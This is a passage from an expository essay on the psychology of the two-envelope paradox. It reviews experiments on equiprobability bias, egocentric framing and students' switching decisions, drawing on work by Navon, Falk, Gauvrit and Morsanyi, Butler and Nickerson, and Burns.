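Navon and colleagues came closer to asking for a verdict in a pre-test with 58 other students. They described a slow supermarket queue and a second queue, out of sight, and said that one was moving twice as fast as the other. Thirty-six percent of the students would change queues, and 29 percent found the matching expected-value argument reasonable. But a slow queue is itself some evidence that you are in the slower one, so these students had a better reason to switch than someone with a sealed envelope. For most people, then, the question is why the error is so hard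 to find.

### Why even odds seem right

One possible reason the argument convinces is the uniformity belief, the tendency to treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely even when the evidence makes them unequal. Falk and Lann (2008) studied this belief. Gauvrit and Morsanyi (2014) describe one of Falk and Lann's problems in *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective*. There are three cards. One is red on both sides, one is green on both sides, and one has a red side and a green side. You put a random card on the table and see red. It must be the all-red card or the mixed one, and people typically say that these are equally likely. But the all-red card has two red sides that could be facing up and the mixed card has only one, so the probability that you have the all-red card is 2/3.

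According to Gauvrit and Morsanyi, people solve such problems by listing the cases and giving them equal probabilities. When new information eliminates a case, they give equal probabilities to the rest. Finding $20 in an envelope eliminates every pair of amounts except ($10, $20) and ($20, $40), so each of these seems to have probability 1/2.

Some problems of this kind mislead almost everyone. Gauvrit and Morsanyi cite a 2013 study that asked students about a Mr Smith, who has two children, at least one of them a boy. Of 53 students with no special training, 96 percent thought the other child was equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and only 2 percent gave the correct response. The textbook probability of two boys is 1/3, because boy-girl, girl-boy and boy-boy are equally likely. Among 55 students who had done exercises with dice and coins, 89 percent still chose even odds.

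These figures overstate the error somewhat, because the problem doesn't say how you learned about the boy. If you happened to meet one of the two children and it was a boy, 1/2 is correct. The same students did far better with a raffle among nine boys and six girls, where only 9 percent of the untrained group thought a boy and a girl were equally likely to win. So people seem to fall back on even odds when the cases are hard to count, but not everywhere. Falk and Lann made the cases easier to tell apart by giving them people's names instead of abstract labels, one of the changes Gauvrit and Morsanyi recommend.

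Gauvrit and Morsanyi report that the bias tends to grow with training in probability. They attribute this to classroom examples, which mostly use fair coins, fair dice and well-shuffled cards. This could be one reason mathematically trained readers also have trouble with the envelopes.

The envelopes are also harder than the cards in one respect. You can correct your answer about the cards by counting red sides, but in the usual envelope puzzle you aren't told whether the host was more likely to use $10 and $20 or $20 and $40, so you have no better number than 1/2. For a single amount, 1/2 may even be a reasonable estimate. It can't be right for every amount at once, but someone looking at $20 has little reason to think about the others.

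How a question divides up the possibilities also affects the probabilities people give. Gauvrit and Morsanyi describe an experiment in which people tended to give a 50 percent chance that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", but a 1/7 chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two statements mean the same thing, but the first suggests two cases and the second suggests seven. In the envelope puzzle, you can divide the cases by whether you picked the smaller or the larger envelope, or by whether the other envelope holds half or double the $20 you found. Even odds seem natural for both divisions, but choosing an envelope at random guarantees them only for the first.

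### Why your own amount seems fixed

The uniformity belief explains why people get the probabilities wrong. But if 5A/4 is an overall average, the probabilities are right and the mistake is using A for two different amounts, as Falk pointed out in 2008. Something else must explain why people overlook that mistake.

Navon and colleagues blame what they call egocentric framing. People usually know what they have and are uncertain about the rest of the world, so "I have A" seems like a settled fact even when the envelope is sealed. The other envelope then looks like an ordinary bet, with A to gain and only A/2 to lose. An outsider would say that one player has X and the other has 2X, so switching gains or loses X. Navon and colleagues also reverse the argument, following a suggestion from Jeff Miller. If you treat the other player's amount as fixed at Y, yours is either 2Y or Y/2. By the same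 arithmetic, your envelope is then worth 5Y/4, which favors keeping it.

Ordinary language can create the same impression. Markovitch (2015), in *The Psychology of The Two Envelope Problem*, describes two commuters, Alice and Bob. Bob travels twice as far as Alice one day and half as far the next, and so on. It sounds as if Alice's journey never changes, in which case Bob travels further over the year. But Alice might travel one mile and Bob two on the first day, and the other way round on the second, making their totals over a leap year equal. Markovitch compares this to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, where the part you see as the object makes the rest look like background. In the puzzle, the envelope in your hand is the object. If you picked up the envelope you didn't want and left your chosen one on the table, the chosen one should seem uncertain, and you might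 be reluctant to give it up. This would be easy to test, but Markovitch offers no data.

Navon and colleagues' data, from a simulated two-lane drive, support their theory only weakly. One lane, chosen at random, was always twice as fast as the other. Over 60 trials, 94 students switched lanes 62 percent of the time after being in the slow lane and 23 percent of the time after being in the fast one. If they had thought "the other lane will be twice or half as fast as mine", they would have had the same reason to switch in both cases. A belief that slow lanes stay slow explains the difference better. Navon and colleagues reply that students also switched fairly often when the screen showed no traffic, but someone with no information might switch for no particular reason.

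They also take the theory too far when they say that a player learns nothing useful by opening her envelope. In the game with ten amounts, a player who finds $1,024 knows that she has the larger sum.

Readers may also be imagining a game in which the argument is correct. The usual wording doesn't say how the host chose the amounts, so readers have to assume a method. If you picture Nalebuff's coin-toss game with yourself as Ali, whose envelope the host fills first, the other envelope is worth 5A/4 on average. Navon and colleagues suggest that people tacitly assume a story like this one, which would explain why each step of the argument seems sound to them.

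Nickerson and Falk's 2006 solution begins in the same place. As Navon and colleagues summarise it, one envelope holds X and the other is worth 5X/4 on average. You don't know which one you have, so each is worth 9X/8 to you. This fits the coin-toss game when you don't know whose envelope the host filled first. (If X averages $50.50, it gives the $56.81 in the table in the previous section.) Navon and colleagues find it awkward to introduce a difference between the envelopes and then cancel it out. But for explaining the paradox to a puzzled reader, the solution has the advantage of keeping the 5/4 that seemed convincing. The reader only has to see that she might be holding the envelope that is worth more on average.

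A reader could make several of these mistakes at once. To separate their effects, you would have to show people the argument with one source of confusion removed, for instance by writing out both amounts in each case, and see whether fewer of them accepted it. Butler and Nickerson, and later Burns, instead studied which envelope people choose.

### A cut-off at $50

Butler and Nickerson's students played the versions of the E1 and E2 game set out in the previous section. In the versions with an opened envelope, the students said whether they would switch if they found $1, $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100. According to Burns, they tended to switch below $50 and keep above it, whether or not the version gave them a reason to. Few consistently made the best choice. Butler and Nickerson concluded that their students mostly ignored the logical structure of the game and relied on simple rules of thumb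 or folk wisdom.

The rule is better than this verdict suggests. By the calculation in the previous section, it is the best policy for a player who knows she has opened E2. If she doesn't know which envelope she has, the rule loses her nothing at the six amounts in the experiment. It does badly only for a player who knows she has E1, whose average falls from $63.13 to $53.69 if she keeps everything above $50.

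The mistake was to apply one rule to every version of the problem. A student who knew she had E1 and kept $60 was ignoring the coin toss.

Navon and colleagues report that only 4 of 30 students switched in the version closest to the standard puzzle. Neither choice is better, so none of the 30 made a mistake, but indifferent people choosing at random would have split more evenly. Navon and colleagues also point out that students in these experiments switched at considerable rates when the problem gave them an explicit reason to. People seem to prefer keeping their envelope when they see no reason to switch, which fits the results from the 77 students in Haifa.

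### Do people take the possible amounts into account?

Burns thought Butler and Nickerson had been too pessimistic. If people follow something like the profitable strategy from the previous section and switch less often the more money they find, their choices should depend on both the size of the sum and where it falls in the range of possible amounts.

Burns tested this with psychology students at the University of Sydney, who imagined opening one envelope in the standard game. Each student saw one amount and one description of the possible sums. Burns excluded 37 of 235 students from the second experiment and 17 of 103 from the third because they could not correctly state the most the other envelope could hold.

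| Experiment | What students knew about the amounts | Switched at the lower amount | Switched at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (160 students) | At most $200 | 80% at $10 | 32% |
| 1 | No limit | 73% at $10 | 56% |
| 2 (198 students) | At most $200 | 65% at $50 | 30% |
| 2 | At most $10,000 | 55% at $50 | 60% |
| 3 (86 students) | At most $200, all amounts equally likely | 58% at $50 | 26% |
| 3 | At most $200, very low and very high amounts more likely | 25% at $50 | 42% |

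In the second experiment, raising the limit from $200 to $10,000 doubled the share of students who switched at $100. The sum was the same in both groups, so its size can't explain the difference. The first experiment shows a similar effect, but it only just reaches statistical significance (p = .049, compared with .004 in the second).

$100 may feel like less money next to $10,000. To check, Burns asked the students in the second experiment how likely it had been, before anyone opened an envelope, that theirs would hold at least the amount they found. With the $200 limit, the average answers were 57 percent for $50 and 47 percent for $100. With the $10,000 limit, they were 54 and 58 percent. The group least willing to switch gave the lowest average answer, and Burns takes this as evidence that the students' choices reflected a sense of which amounts were likely.

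That sense must have been very rough. If the smaller amount is equally likely to be anything up to half the limit, the correct answers are 62.5 and 25 percent with the $200 limit, and about 99 percent for both amounts with the $10,000 limit. The students' average answers were all close to 50 percent. They also answered this question after choosing an envelope, so some may have adjusted their estimate to fit their choice.

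It is also doubtful that $100 was a good place to stop switching, because $100 can still be the smaller sum under a $200 limit. If the smaller sum is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars up to 100, a student who finds $100 has an even chance of $50 or $200 in the other envelope, which is worth $125 on average. The limit guarantees that she has the larger sum only if she finds more than $100. Yet the students were least willing to switch at $100. Still, if the envelopes held $50 and $100, a player who followed their pattern, switching 65 percent of the time at $50 and 30 percent of the time at $100, would average $83.75, compared with $75 for one who always kept.

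The third experiment is the best evidence for Burns's view, because the limit was $200 for everyone and only the stated distribution changed. When very low and very high amounts are more likely, a player with $100 has more reason to hope for $200, and a player with $50 has less reason to hope for $100. The students' choices moved in both directions. But each group had only 19 to 24 people. In the condition with more extreme amounts, 25 and 42 percent were about 5 of 20 students and 10 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Burns acknowledges that the distributions shown to the students could describe the smaller sums or the larger sums but not both, and says that more research is needed. In the longer 2015 version of the work, Burns still concludes that people respond to where a sum falls in the distribution, but adds that the size of the sum did not always affect their decisions.

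### Believing in even odds and keeping the money

The second experiment also asked students for the chance that the envelope they had opened held the larger sum. Of these students, 92.2 percent gave the answer in step 6 of the switching argument, exactly 50 percent, whatever the amount and the limit. At even odds, the other envelope has an expected value of $125 for someone who finds $100, but 70 percent of the students who found $100 under the $200 limit kept their envelope.

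Caution could explain this without any inconsistency. Someone who would be as pleased to double their money as upset to halve it would be indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $50 or $200, and anyone slightly more cautious would keep the $100. But caution alone doesn't explain why the limit mattered so much, since students faced the same two sums under either limit and nearly all gave the same odds.

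The students may have used "50 percent" to mean that they didn't know, rather than as a number to calculate with. Falk and Konold describe interviews in which people took a forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain to mean that the forecaster didn't know. Some explained the 50 percent for a coin as "You can't tell". If Burns's students meant the same, they were not agreeing to a premise about expected values and had no reason to multiply anything by 1/2. Burns suggests that people can respond to a distribution without being aware of it, and that the question about even odds touched too directly on the intuition that two options mean 50 percent each.

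Butler and Nickerson's conclusion differs less from Burns's than it seems to. "Switch if the sum is low for this game, and keep it if it is high" is a simple heuristic that still accounts for the range of possible sums. It fits both the cut-off at $50 when E1 could hold up to $100 and the greater willingness to switch from $100 when the limit was $10,000. Players can follow it without estimating probabilities, and Burns agrees that people often misunderstand how the versions of the game differ. But the heuristic doesn't predict that people will switch more at $100 than at $50 when they hear that extreme amounts are common. To do that, they would have to think about how likely each sum is, and the evidence that they do comes from the 44 students in that condition.
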